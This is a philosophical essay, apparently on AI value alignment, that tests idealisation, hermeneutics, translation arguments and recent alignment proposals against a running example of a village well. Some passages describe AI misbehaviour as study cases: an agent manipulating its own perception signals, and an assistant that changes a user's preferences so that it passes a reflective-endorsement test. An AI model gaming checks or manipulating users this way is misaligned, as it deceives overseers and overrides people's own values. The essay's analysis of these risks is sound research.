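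A reader of his essay suggested improving people in small steps, with each version approving the next. The reader thought this would work best at the start, when the improvements are urgent and obvious, and would lead to hard questions about which idealisation is best. Even the first steps can favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others. Another reader warned against deferring to an idealised self merely in the hope that different idealisation procedures agree. A person with firm convictions could lose something she cares about, and if the procedures disagreed, she would have given it up for a more or less arbitrary result.

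**Passivity.** Suppose Amina should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has it. She asks herself whether to forgive the householder. The answer is whatever a fully informed Amina would do, but she is that Amina, and she is waiting for the answer. She can simply choose, but then she is no longer trying to match a standard. The philosopher thinks that people who hold this view too often picture their idealised values as facts that already exist for them to discover, much as a believer in independent moral truth would.

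He concludes that idealisation can't provide a privileged standard of value unless strong empirical assumptions hold, for instance about convergence. He still thinks people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how far to trust the verdicts of various hypothetical selves, which he compares to advisers. A friend was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort, and he answered that the friend could reject that self and the parts of him that led to it. He finds this closer to existentialism than to the search for a hidden truth, and says he hasn't fully worked it out.

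This conclusion is harder to apply to an AI system than to a person. Amina can listen to several possible selves and make up her mind, but a system acting for her may have to decide before she does. Whether it predicts her choice or asks her, it has to pick a way of presenting the options, such as the table, the story or the film. One reader of the essay also objected that nobody can stand at an infinite distance from their hypothetical selves and pick the ones worth hearing. Amina would judge hers with the concepts she already has.

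## Whether reflection can get outside its own language and tradition

Amina has to judge her possible selves with the concepts she already has, so it may seem that she can never get beyond those concepts. This conclusion runs together three claims about reflection and its medium:

- Reflection always uses some medium.
- Reflection cannot criticise the medium it uses.
- Reflection cannot leave the medium it began in.

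Reflection always seems to use some medium, as Velleman's objection to Brandt brought out, but it doesn't follow that there is a particular medium it can never leave. Amina might think in her village's terms as a girl and, after twenty years in a city, in terms her old neighbours would hardly follow, though she would always have been thinking in some set of terms.

People can criticise a language or tradition while using it. One can say in English that the word "bank" is ambiguous, and a villager can complain in the village's language that "guest" has never covered lepers. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. People might eventually revise every part of their knowledge, but they can't revise it all at once, and they may overlook faults in the parts they are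 relying on.

People can learn a new concept without defining it in terms of older ones. Amina learned "inhospitable" from her aunt's example, and children must learn their first words in some such way, since they have no earlier words to define them with. This counts against the argument that nobody leaves their first medium because people must define each new concept in older terms, so that it only abbreviates what those terms could already express.

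### Gadamer on inherited prejudgments

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is often read as saying that people are trapped in their traditions. His main work, *Truth and Method* (1960), is about hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Earlier theorists wanted historians to set aside their own time and reconstruct what an author had in mind. Gadamer thought this was impossible, because everyone starts from inherited prejudgments. Prejudgments also make understanding possible, since a historian with no sense of what matters would have no questions to ask. David Linge's introduction to Gadamer's essay collection *Philosophical Hermeneutics* (1976) gives the example of Theodor Mommsen's history of Rome, a masterpiece of critical method from which a reader can still tell when and where Mommsen wrote it.

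People can correct their prejudgments. A text may contradict what its reader expected and change the reader's view of the subject. Gadamer calls this a fusion of horizons, where a horizon is what a person can see from where they stand. He thought that in a genuine conversation the partners are "far less the leaders of it than the led". If Amina and an interviewer talked about the householder in this way, both might change their minds, and neither could have planned the result. A value learner designed only to record Amina's opinion would therefore have to avoid genuine conversation with her.

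Gadamer also held that understanding a rule includes applying it to a case, as a judge does with a law. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) brings this idea to AI alignment, drawing on research by Buyl and colleagues, who examined data in which annotators choose the better of two AI responses according to stated principles. In a large share of cases, the principles conflicted or favoured neither response, so the annotators had to use their own discretion. They sometimes disagreed even where all the relevant principles favoured the same response. This is good evidence that lists of principles leave many cases open. It is weaker evidence for Gadamer's larger claim, because an annotator could also settle an open case by choosing at random.

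### Habermas on power in language

Jürgen Habermas criticised Gadamer in 1967, and the two exchanged replies over several years. Habermas accepted that no interpreter stands outside history. As Mendelson explains in *The Habermas-Gadamer Debate*, Habermas objected that Gadamer underestimated what reflection does to a tradition and overlooked how work and power influence what people say.

His objection about power matters more for value learning. Suppose the villagers call a traveller with money a "guest" and one without money a "beggar". Householders owe water to guests but not to beggars, and a beggar who complains is "ungrateful". These distinctions benefit the families who own the wells, but everyone uses the words sincerely, including the poor. If a learner asks the villagers whether the householder wronged a penniless traveller, they will say no without being threatened. They may still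 agree only because the well owners have always had the power to punish anyone who talked differently.

Habermas called this systematically distorted communication. His paper *On Systematically Distorted Communication* (1970) takes psychoanalysis as its model. A patient's behaviour may make no sense even to the patient, and the analyst makes it intelligible by explaining how it arose, which requires a theory as well as skill in interpretation. A critic of the village would similarly need a theory of how ownership of the wells had affected the use of "beggar".

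The critic also needs a standard for telling a distorted agreement from a good one. Habermas finds it in the conditions of unforced argument. Anyone who argues in earnest assumes that agreement should come from reasons, which is why it would be odd to say you had *convinced* a neighbour by threatening to cut off his water. Habermas develops this assumption into what he calls the ideal speech situation, in which everyone may speak, question any claim and express their own needs, and people change their minds only because of the better argument. If the villagers would stop agreeing about beggars once beggars could speak on equal terms, their present agreement is false in Habermas's sense.

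### Gadamer's rejoinder

Gadamer replied in a 1967 essay, translated in *Philosophical Hermeneutics*. He denied that work and politics lie outside interpretation, since people can understand and talk about them, and he argued that unmasking a pretence is itself a case of understanding. Mendelson thinks this is partly right but misses the difference between understanding something and explaining what caused it. Amina can understand what her neighbours mean by "beggar" without knowing why they have the word, and a causal explanation of the word might change her attitude to it.

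They also disagreed about authority. Gadamer held that people often accept someone's authority because they recognise that the person knows more than they do, so reflecting on an inherited belief need not destroy the belief. Amina may think over her aunt's teaching about guests as an adult and conclude that her aunt was right. Habermas answered that a teacher's authority also rests on rewards and punishments, and that a grown pupil can recognise this. Mendelson adds that, on Habermas's view, Amina may still accept the teaching after reflecting on it, but she will no longer accept it merely because her aunt taught it. Habermas seems to have the better argument, though the dispute concerns why people hold their values and doesn't always affect which values they hold.

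Gadamer's deeper worry is that reflection brings before a person some of what otherwise happens behind her back, "but not everything". While Amina examines the word "beggar", she relies on "fair", "own" and "need", which she could examine only by relying on other words. Habermas could accept this, because he wanted to remove blockages to communication and never promised complete self-knowledge. So neither believed that reflection can do without a medium or that it is powerless to criticise one.

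Gadamer also attacked the comparison with psychoanalysis. A patient goes to a doctor for help, but nobody has appointed the social critic to treat the villagers, and it is unclear who should decide which of them are deluded. Habermas answered that a critical theory is confirmed only when the people it describes recognise themselves in it without being manipulated. This safeguard is weaker if the critic is a persuasive AI system. In the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, most users denied being influenced, although the researchers could measure the effect. The villagers might therefore recognise themselves in whatever account the system gave them, without noticing its influence.

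### What unforced argument presupposes

Habermas's ideal is a standard for people who already share a language. They must be able to understand each other's claims and recognise roughly the same things as reasons. They also need suitable concepts. If nobody in the village has ever thought of sharing out water by need, a perfectly equal discussion without force might never reach the idea.

The ideal may also contain more morality than arguing requires. Suppose the villagers try to convince each other with reasons, but think that elders should speak first and the young should listen. They have never thought that everyone affected has an equal right to speak. Habermas would say that they are already committed to this equal right, because excluding someone could exclude a good argument. That gives them a reason to listen to anyone who might be right, but not clearly a reason to treat everyone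 as an equal, which is what would help the beggars.

Mendelson defends Habermas on most points but notes that this ideal can become a political standard only in societies whose own traditions already approach it. A critic may therefore do better to start from a promise in the tradition that people have not kept. In the village, that might be a proverb that every traveller is a guest. Gross, in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, argues that critique also needs an idea of truth as more than agreement. This seems right, since even people who argue without coercion can all be mistaken.

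An older suggestion from the Frankfurt School, the group of social theorists to which Habermas belonged, places the standard in language itself. Freyenhagen, in *The Linguistic Turn in the Early Frankfurt School*, reads Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno alongside the later Wittgenstein. On this reading, no standpoint exists outside language, but language is inseparable from the human form of life, so no ideology can remove every trace of what people need. The word "thirst", for instance, will stay connected to the need for water whatever the well owners teach. If Freyenhagen is right, critics can appeal to something human beings have in common, though it lies within language rather than beneath it. He concedes that this provides resources for criticism but no premises from which to deduce, say, whether same-sex marriage should be legal. The villagers probably could not use it to work out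 how much water a householder must give.

### A language that nobody could translate

Talk of being trapped in a medium suggests that other media are out of reach. Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that this picture makes no sense in its extreme form. A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts through which people are supposed to organise their experience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

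1. People who have different conceptual schemes have languages that they cannot translate into each other.
2. So a wholly different scheme would belong to a language that we could not translate at all.
3. To count such a thing as a scheme, we must say how it relates to the world or to experience. The usual answers are that a scheme organises them or that it fits them.
4. We can make sense of organising only where there are several things to organise. If we can say which things a language organises, it has words for many of the things we have words for, and we can translate some of it.
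5. To say that a scheme fits all the evidence is just to say that it is largely true.
6. We have no grasp of what it would be for sentences to be true that is independent of translating them.
7. So we can make no sense of a wholly different scheme.

Davidson uses a wardrobe to illustrate the point about organising. A person can tidy the shirts and shoes inside it, but would be baffled if told to organise the wardrobe itself and not the things in it. His point about truth relies on the logician Alfred Tarski. A Tarski-style account of truth for French implies that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white, and whoever writes "snow is white" in that sentence has translated the French.

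If Davidson's argument works, nobody can be confined to a language or tradition that gives them no way to understand others. Something that nobody could even begin to translate wouldn't be a rival way of seeing the world, because we would have no reason to say it was about the world. Davidson does not conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because he thinks that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

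The argument also counts against the search for something beneath all languages and traditions. That search assumes a division between raw content and the concepts that organise it. In Amina's case, it assumes that she has a bare response to the householder, which one village organises as a concern for guests and another as a concern for fairness. But we can't say what the bare response is without describing it, and any description uses concepts. The idea that we are trapped inside our language and the idea that we could get beneath it both depend on this division, which Davidson rejects.

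The experiments on newborns are still relevant. Davidson never denied that people have sensations and reactions before they have language, or that these help to cause their later beliefs. A learner could find such a cause and describe it in its own language, but no such cause would by itself settle how everyone ought to describe it.

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument makes too much depend on what we can understand. If nobody's mind developed beyond that of a nine-year-old, nobody could understand Gödel's theorem, but it would be absurd for them to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Other beings might likewise understand things that we cannot, and the philosopher's idealised self with a brain the size of a galaxy would be such a being. A follower of Davidson can reply that we share a great deal with nine-year-olds, so this is not a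 complete failure of translation. But even a partial failure would be serious if it covered everything the enlarged self cared about.

### When only part of a language fails to translate

Davidson also discusses partial failures of translation. A friend who sees a ketch, a type of two-masted boat, and calls it a "yawl" may have misjudged where its smaller mast stands, or he may use "yawl" for the boats that others call ketches. An interpreter following the principle of charity chooses the explanation that makes the best overall sense of the friend. Davidson concludes that there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. A villager who calls the householder's refusal "hospitable" may know about the poisoned well, or she may mean something unusual by the word.

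Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to think that partial failures of translation are more than differences of belief. In a 1983 essay, he distinguished translating a language from learning it. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Their phrase "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen and sometimes to air with extra oxygen, while "phlogiston" referred to nothing. No modern word can replace either term in every sentence. But historians can learn to use the terms as the chemists did and teach their readers to do the same, so it is possible to understand a word without being able to translate it.

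Kuhn's distinction is compatible with Davidson's main conclusion, since historians can learn about phlogiston only because they share most of their other words with the chemists. But it shows how people with different concepts can still understand each other. It also fits what McDowell said about outsiders and thick concepts. A system that paired each of the villagers' words with a word of its own might get "water", "thirst" and "rope" right but get "guest" wrong. It would do better to learn "guest" as a child in the village does. Even then, a person who knows two languages has to act, and the same choice may look shameful in one and merely practical in the other.

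### Disagreeing or talking past each other

Suppose two villages have thought about the well for centuries with full information and still give different verdicts. If they mean the same thing by "wrong", at least one seems mistaken. But if they mean different things, both verdicts could be true, and more thinking would not make them match.

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment about this called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts Hilary Putnam's story of a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ. A visitor from Earth who says that water is H₂O isn't contradicting them, and once everyone knows the chemistry, they have nothing left to argue about.

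Horgan and Timmons criticised philosophers such as Richard Boyd, who held that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word, as H₂O regulates the use of "water". They suppose that the consequences of actions regulate the use of moral words on Earth, but that certain duties regulate it on Moral Twin Earth, because people there are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy. People on Moral Twin Earth still use "right" and "wrong" to judge actions, and normally try to do what they call right. Suppose a visitor from Earth says it is right to take ten spare cups of water from an unwilling householder to save a traveller, and a native says it is wrong, because the water is the householder's. On Boyd's theory, both statements may be true, because they are about different properties. Horgan and Timmons think it is much more natural to say that the two speakers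 disagree about what is right. They conclude that the property regulating a moral word can't be what gives the word its meaning.

Their intuition is persuasive, but it may not show that both groups mean the same thing. Janice Dowell argues that our intuitions about what words mean in an imaginary language are poor evidence, because we don't speak it. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell point out that people can disagree while using a word in different senses. Two people who argue about whether waterboarding is torture may know all the same facts and be arguing about how to use the word "torture", which matters because calling something torture has consequences. The visitor and the native could likewise be arguing about how to use "right".

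An AI system would face a conflict on either view, since the ten cups can't both go to the traveller and stay with the householder. If one side is mistaken, the system could try to resolve the conflict by looking for the mistake. But if each side is correctly applying a different concept, there may be no mistake to find, and the system would have to find a compromise or choose between the concepts.

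Matti Eklund examines that choice in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community whose word for "ought" guides action just as ours does, so that people who accept that they ought to do something normally set about doing it. But the word applies to different actions. Each community can say truly, in its own language, that it does what it ought to do. When either community asks which of the two concepts people *ought* to use, it asks with its own "ought", so the answer may be its own concept. There seems to be a further question about which concept is really the right one, but it is hard to word neutrally.

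One solution, which Eklund explores, is that a concept's role in guiding action determines what it applies to. Then two concepts with the same role would have to apply to the same actions, and the communities would disagree after all. This would suit people who believe that the world itself favours some ways of acting over others, but they would need to explain how a concept's role could be enough to determine what it applies to. Without such an explanation, the problem affects extrapolated volition too. Two idealised Aminas could each be consistent, fully informed and faithful to her own idea of what matters, and still favour opposite actions. If they used the same word, a system that compared only their sentences might mistake this conflict for agreement.

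### When the terms of a goal disappear

Learning more can also change an agent's ontology, its model of what the world contains, so that it no longer includes the things the agent's goal was about. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. De Blanc's example is a machine that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what its goal requires.

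One could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its senses stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, not just what the agent perceives, and the agent might manipulate its own signals. If Amina's goal were only to never *see* anyone refuse water, a system could achieve it by building a wall around the well.

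He proposes translating the goal instead. The agent matches each state of affairs in its new model with one or more in the old model, and then uses the old values:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

Here s is a state in the new model, o is a state in the old one, and U is the value of a state. The term φ(o | s) is the probability that the method matches s to o, and the sum covers all the old states. De Blanc chooses φ and a second map in the other direction so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible when predicting the results of the agent's actions and what the agent will see.

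De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best match from ten runs of his program, with rounded figures. The last column adds a less convenient case, in which the goal is to stand in the third location from the left.

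| New location | Matching old location | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's own goal, the agent goes to the right end, as expected. With the other goal, it goes to location 4. In the old corridor, location 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but no location in the new corridor is both. The agent should now go to location 3 if it had wanted to be two steps from something on the left, or to location 4 if it had wanted to be next to the right end. The method selects location 4 because that makes the two models match better, regardless of why the agent had the goal. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for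 large models.

People go through similar changes. Suppose Amina's village believes that dead ancestors return in the bodies of strangers, and her goal is to give the ancestors water. Then she learns that the dead do not return. Her goal, taken literally, is now impossible. If she matches her old model of the world to the new one by what she can observe, she will go on giving water to strangers, because they still knock, drink and leave as the ancestors seemed to. But if she cared about the dead themselves, she might give up on strangers and look after the graves. Each response preserves part of the old goal, and she can't determine which part to keep just from learning that the dead do not return.

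De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when this happens. This would be useful, but it would only show what people do, and two villages might do different things. A learner could also ask Amina beforehand whether she would want the stranger to drink if no ancestor were in him. She can understand this question while she still believes in returning ancestors, and her answer would show what part the belief plays in her concern. But this method works only for discoveries that she already has the language and concepts to understand.

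## Alignment targets that do without a baseline

Amina's village may never settle whether it really cared about the ancestors or about the strangers, but householders still have to decide what to do when travellers knock. They mostly manage without first agreeing on what they would want under ideal conditions. Several recent proposals for AI alignment start from this observation. Under these proposals, a system would fit in with standards that people already apply to each other, or would be limited in how it may change people, so nobody would have to find a layer of values beneath language and culture.

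### Appropriateness instead of a hidden goal

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think that societies contain conflicts that no amount of argument would remove, and hold together because they have ways of settling or preventing those conflicts. In their view, much talk of alignment assumes instead that the members of a society share some deep objective, such as reducing suffering, and disagree only because they misunderstand each other or haven't discovered what their better selves would endorse. They cite Yudkowsky's paper on CEV as an example. If they are right about these conflicts, a search for the common goal may end with one group imposing its values on the others.

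This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, since CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. But if those wishes never agree on anything important, CEV would have nothing to act on, while customs for living with disagreement would still work.

In place of the hidden goal, Leibo and colleagues put appropriateness, the sense of what one may do, say or wear in a given situation. They explain how it works among strangers using three simpler notions:

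- A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent.
- A *sanction* is anything people say or do to convey social approval or disapproval.
- A *norm* exists when it is conventional across a large group to approve of some behaviour, or to disapprove of its opposite.

Suppose Amina's neighbours, like their parents before them, scold householders who turn travellers away and praise those who give them water. Giving water is then a norm, whatever each neighbour thinks or feels. A system can learn this norm from what the villagers say and do, without deciding whether Amina recoiled at cruelty, inhospitality or unfairness. If the villagers also scold people who turn away merchants already carrying plenty of water, the norm covers merchants too. Some norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, are hard to put into words, but a system could learn them in the same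 way.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that people decide what to do somewhat as a language model produces text, by generating a likely continuation of the situation so far. They also think language models have made some older alignment worries outdated. Researchers used to ask how a designer could write a reward function for a cleaning robot so that it throws away sweet wrappers but keeps a stray phone. A language model can already predict which of these somebody is likely to want back, and the designer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

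The point about common sense is fair, but precedents don't cover every case, and neither did Amina's three recoils. If the village has never had a drought, its record of scolding and praise doesn't determine what a householder should do when the well is half empty. A language model will produce some continuation, but under the theory of appropriateness, probably nothing makes that continuation right or wrong until the villagers start approving or disapproving.

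### Standards for a system's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that aligning a system means satisfying preferences, whether one person's or everyone's added together. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, including thick concepts, so a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what explains it. They add that people may hold values they can't weigh on a single scale, and that rational choice theory covers how to pursue preferences but provides no standard for judging which ones are acceptable.

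One proposal is to align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate its standards. This separates whether an answer meets a standard from whether the person judging it likes it, which training from human feedback tends to conflate. For example, someone might prefer an assistant that always takes their side in quarrels, yet agree that a system for settling disputes should hear both sides.

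Suppose the village installs a system to manage a shared well. After some argument, villagers and travellers agree that it should give two cups to anyone who arrives thirsty and shut off the water if it becomes unsafe. Amina agrees because she cares about guests, her neighbour because it seems fair, and a merchant because he may be thirsty himself one day. The system can apply these rules without any information about why people agreed to them. A householder's assistant would have a different standard, perhaps to tell him what state the traveller is in and leave the decision to him.

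This approach depends much less on which intuition Amina had at the well. She can put her objection to the others in her own words and raise it again when an unforeseen case comes up. Negotiating the agreement still requires a shared language, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues aren't looking for anything prior to language.

### Asking which value is wiser

People who negotiate may also learn something, and the chatbot interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues were part of a larger procedure meant to record what people learn. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, asked people what they pay attention to when they choose, and did not accept single words such as "honesty" as values. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked about a time they had lived by it, or about a person they admired. From the answers it wrote a "values card" listing the things that mattered to the person for their own sake. Two people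 who both value honesty could get quite different cards, because one might attend to the strength of the evidence and the other to whether the words feel true as she says them.

Amina might mention the traveller's cracked lips or the closed gate when asked what she noticed at the well. The first suggests concern about thirst and the second concern about guests, so the question reveals more than a choice among four words would. However, the model still writes the card, and she may approve one that fits only roughly.

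The next step links the cards. A person considers value B wiser than value A in some context if, once they have learned to choose by B, they no longer need A there. B may clarify what mattered about A, or balance A against something else that matters. GPT-4 grouped similar cards and wrote stories in which somebody moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The 500 participants produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows.

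The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links that lead to them. A value ranks higher if arrows point to it, especially from high-ranking values. If some people think B wiser than A and others think D wiser than B, both judgments raise D's rank.

The participants liked the process. About 97% of them arrived at a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph, even if others had ranked it below another. About 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Some evidence also suggested that the method can bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand. In the 60 interviews where participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22%. It rose in the PageRank ranking as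 more people took part, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

The evidence that the arrows represent wisdom is less convincing. The researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, which they acknowledge lets in the model's biases. People's agreement may partly reflect how persuasive the stories were. A good check would be to reverse the stories and see whether people still approved. Klingefjord and colleagues also point out that the graph contains only one small cycle, in which each value is supposedly wiser than the one before it and the first is wiser than the last. But with only 100 arrows among 85 values, there were few chances for contradictions to appear.

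The graph is meant as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). People say what they care about and check each step themselves, instead of having a system simulate their wiser selves. Its designers hope that even a superintelligent system could propose new arrows for people to check. This might work for small steps, but not for the world of tiny mirrors that a galaxy-sized mind might recommend, because nobody could follow a story that led there.

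### Limits on how a system may change people

An interviewer that helps people find wiser values also changes them. Kanwal and Tran assume that every persistent AI system will influence what people want, and propose rules for how it may do so. In their model, a system tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole course of events, τ, which includes the changes in her preferences and beliefs. It may use only strategies that satisfy certain constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement:

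D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of the period. D measures how dissatisfied she is with how things went, judged by those preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows. The idea is sensible because people often regret getting what they wanted and are glad of efforts they resented at the time. Amina may be annoyed when a traveller wakes her but pleased the next day that she got up.

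The difficulty is that the system's own behaviour helps to determine θ_T. For example, an assistant might advise Amina over a year in either of two ways. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for her dissatisfaction with that year, and ε is 2.

| What the assistant does | By her preferences in January | By her preferences in December |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her to receive travellers, which costs her some sleep | 3 | 3 |
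| Persuades her that travellers have no claim on her water | 8 | 1 |

The rule depends only on her preferences in December, so the assistant that helped her act on her concern for travellers fails and the one that talked her out of it passes. Her approval in December may be sincere, but she gives it because that assistant changed her preferences.

Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, bounded influence, could rule out the second assistant. It limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from a reference path, such as the one they would follow with minimal intervention or, in education, with a human tutor. Like the measure Carroll and colleagues proposed for recommenders, it requires someone to decide which history without the assistant counts as normal.

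Their formula also misses some kinds of influence, because it compares only the average preferences a person would be expected to have with and without the system. Suppose Amina's concern for guests would be 6 out of 10 on the reference path. An assistant that was equally likely to raise it to 9 or lower it to 3 would leave the average at 6, so by this measure it would have no influence on her. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would solve this.

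A further constraint requires that a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values not be in lasting conflict. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works so much to support his family that he neglects them, and who might need to work less. But a system could also remove a conflict by weakening the value. If Amina cares about guests but is always too tired to open the gate, ceasing to care would make her feel less torn.

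### Values in their setting

Cards, negotiated rules and scores all separate values from the lives of the people who hold them. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, draws on anthropology to argue that this distorts the values. She says that values emerge through social practice and are not properties that one can extract from behaviour. One example is Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where the owners of the birds bet equal sums even when one bird was plainly weaker. The bets made no sense as gambling, but the men were showing loyalty and saving face. A system that inferred their values from their bets might conclude that they were bad at judging birds or that they enjoyed losing.

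Timing matters too. Schmer-Galunder cites Marcel Mauss, who studied gift exchange and observed that people return a gift after a delay. Repaying it on the spot would turn it into a purchase. Suppose travellers who receive water in Amina's village often come back months later to help with the harvest. A system could make repayment more reliable by charging each traveller for his cup at the gate. The villagers would provide as much water as before, perhaps more, but they would be selling it.

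This supports the constitution claim well in the case of hospitality, since the value seems to lie partly in the practice, and a system could destroy it while improving every measure of it. It doesn't support the strict form of the access claim, because Geertz was an outsider who came to understand the bets by living among the people who made them. Schmer-Galunder concedes that fieldwork, which takes one to three years, is impractical for AI. She also admits that anthropologists have often imposed their own categories on people, largely in the service of colonial governments.

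She recommends giving the communities affected by AI systems more authority to interpret their own values. But members of a community may interpret the same practice differently. For example, custom kept women out of the Balinese cockfights, and the women might not have described the fights as the men did.

### A village that refuses strangers

Now suppose Amina marries into a village where householders have always refused water to strangers. The wells are full, and nobody believes anything false about travellers. Neighbours scold anyone who gives a stranger a drink, and children learn to keep the gate shut. Amina sees a householder send a thirsty man away, recoils, and asks her assistant whether she should take the man some water.

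An assistant whose alignment target is built from existing practice cannot tell her that the practice is wrong. By Leibo and colleagues' definition, refusing is the norm here. An assistant that had learned what the village finds appropriate would advise her to stay indoors. It would be right about how her neighbours will react, but she may also have wanted to know whether the practice is wrong.

Leibo and colleagues grant that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour, but they also stress that it changes. People acting together can alter how their community treats strangers, though no individual can. If Amina persuaded her neighbours, the assistant would follow the new norm. Until then, it would advise against every cup of water she wanted to give. If her neighbours used the same assistant, its advice would reinforce their disapproval and make the reform less likely.

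One could instead say that the relevant community includes the travellers, who surely disapprove of being left thirsty, but then somebody has to decide whose disapproval counts. Leibo and colleagues think that appropriateness helps people to live together and flourish, so perhaps the better norm is the one that helps more with that. That would be a reasonable way to choose, but it means judging the village by an idea of flourishing that doesn't come from the village's own habits of approval.

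Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a stronger reply, because they ask for agreement from everyone with a stake. A traveller would hardly accept a standard under which the system lets him go thirsty. This gives the people harmed by the practice a say, without requiring a theory of what the villagers want deep down. But the result depends on who takes part and how badly each of them needs a deal. A man who has to drink today may agree to a week's work for a cup of water. Rejecting that bargain as unfair requires a view of the conditions for fair agreement, such as Habermas's, and actual negotiations will only partly meet those conditions.

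The moral graph leaves room for dissent. Amina could contribute a card about thirst, and so could a villager who once nearly died on the road. If most villagers then read a story in which a householder learns to notice who is thirsty, and thought he had become wiser, Amina's value would rise. But they might also approve of a story in which a soft-hearted newcomer learns to protect her household. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that each step rests on the participants' judgment, with no ultimate rule behind it. They also expect that no balancing value will resolve some conflicts in which one side must lose. They still rely on the ideal of people's better judgment after considering a reason to change, but this ideal is modest because living people apply it one step at a time.

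Kanwal and Tran accept the objection. They say that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention is a good way to limit manipulation, but not where existing preferences include discrimination, addiction or violence. In those cases a system may need to intervene, and someone must judge which changes are improvements. Their constraints could therefore limit how an assistant tries to persuade the village without settling whether it should try. They also define the well-being a system should promote as including both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, so their proposal contained an idealised standard from the start.

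*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) would let users and communities decide what flourishing is. The paper denies that this means satisfying every preference, because people can authorise a system to hold them to their own higher goals. If Amina asked her assistant to help her be generous, its encouragement would not be an imposition. But the village could also authorise its assistants to help keep the gates shut, without asking the traveller.

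### A floor beneath local values

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, conclude that AI systems need some standards that no local majority can override. Their main objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that a negotiation among people with bad values may simply endorse those values. They propose four minimum standards: competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A system should solve the user's actual problem within the limits set by the last three, and refuse if it can't. Beyond these standards, it may adapt to local customs and to genuine differences of value, such as how much people owe their families.

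Their evidence makes it hard to defend copying whatever people approve of. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month and that some 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. In surveys in Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They also cite a weaker piece of evidence, that about nine in ten respondents in four Middle Eastern countries said people commonly get jobs through personal connections. This measures how widespread respondents think the practice is, not whether they approve of it.

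The floor would also apply whatever people's extrapolated volition turned out to be. Kazeev and Phan point out that CEV already presupposes accuracy and competence, since it is defined by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But it doesn't guarantee honesty. If idealised people approved of comforting lies, a system following CEV would tell such lies, whereas the floor would forbid them.

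The four parts of the floor do little to protect the thirsty traveller. If a householder asks how to keep strangers away from his well, an assistant can give him accurate, honest and competent advice about walls and signs. Refusing strangers may also be lawful. Kazeev and Phan care most about whether rules apply predictably and to everyone, and a rule that any owner may refuse any stranger meets that standard. Under their test, people may legitimately disagree about a value if both sides respect the floor and no external benchmark shows that one side is right. Refusing strangers seems to pass. They add that systems should keep separate safety limits on help that is lawful but harmful. Those limits might protect the traveller, but that protection would come from outside the floor, and somebody would have to decide what counts as harm.

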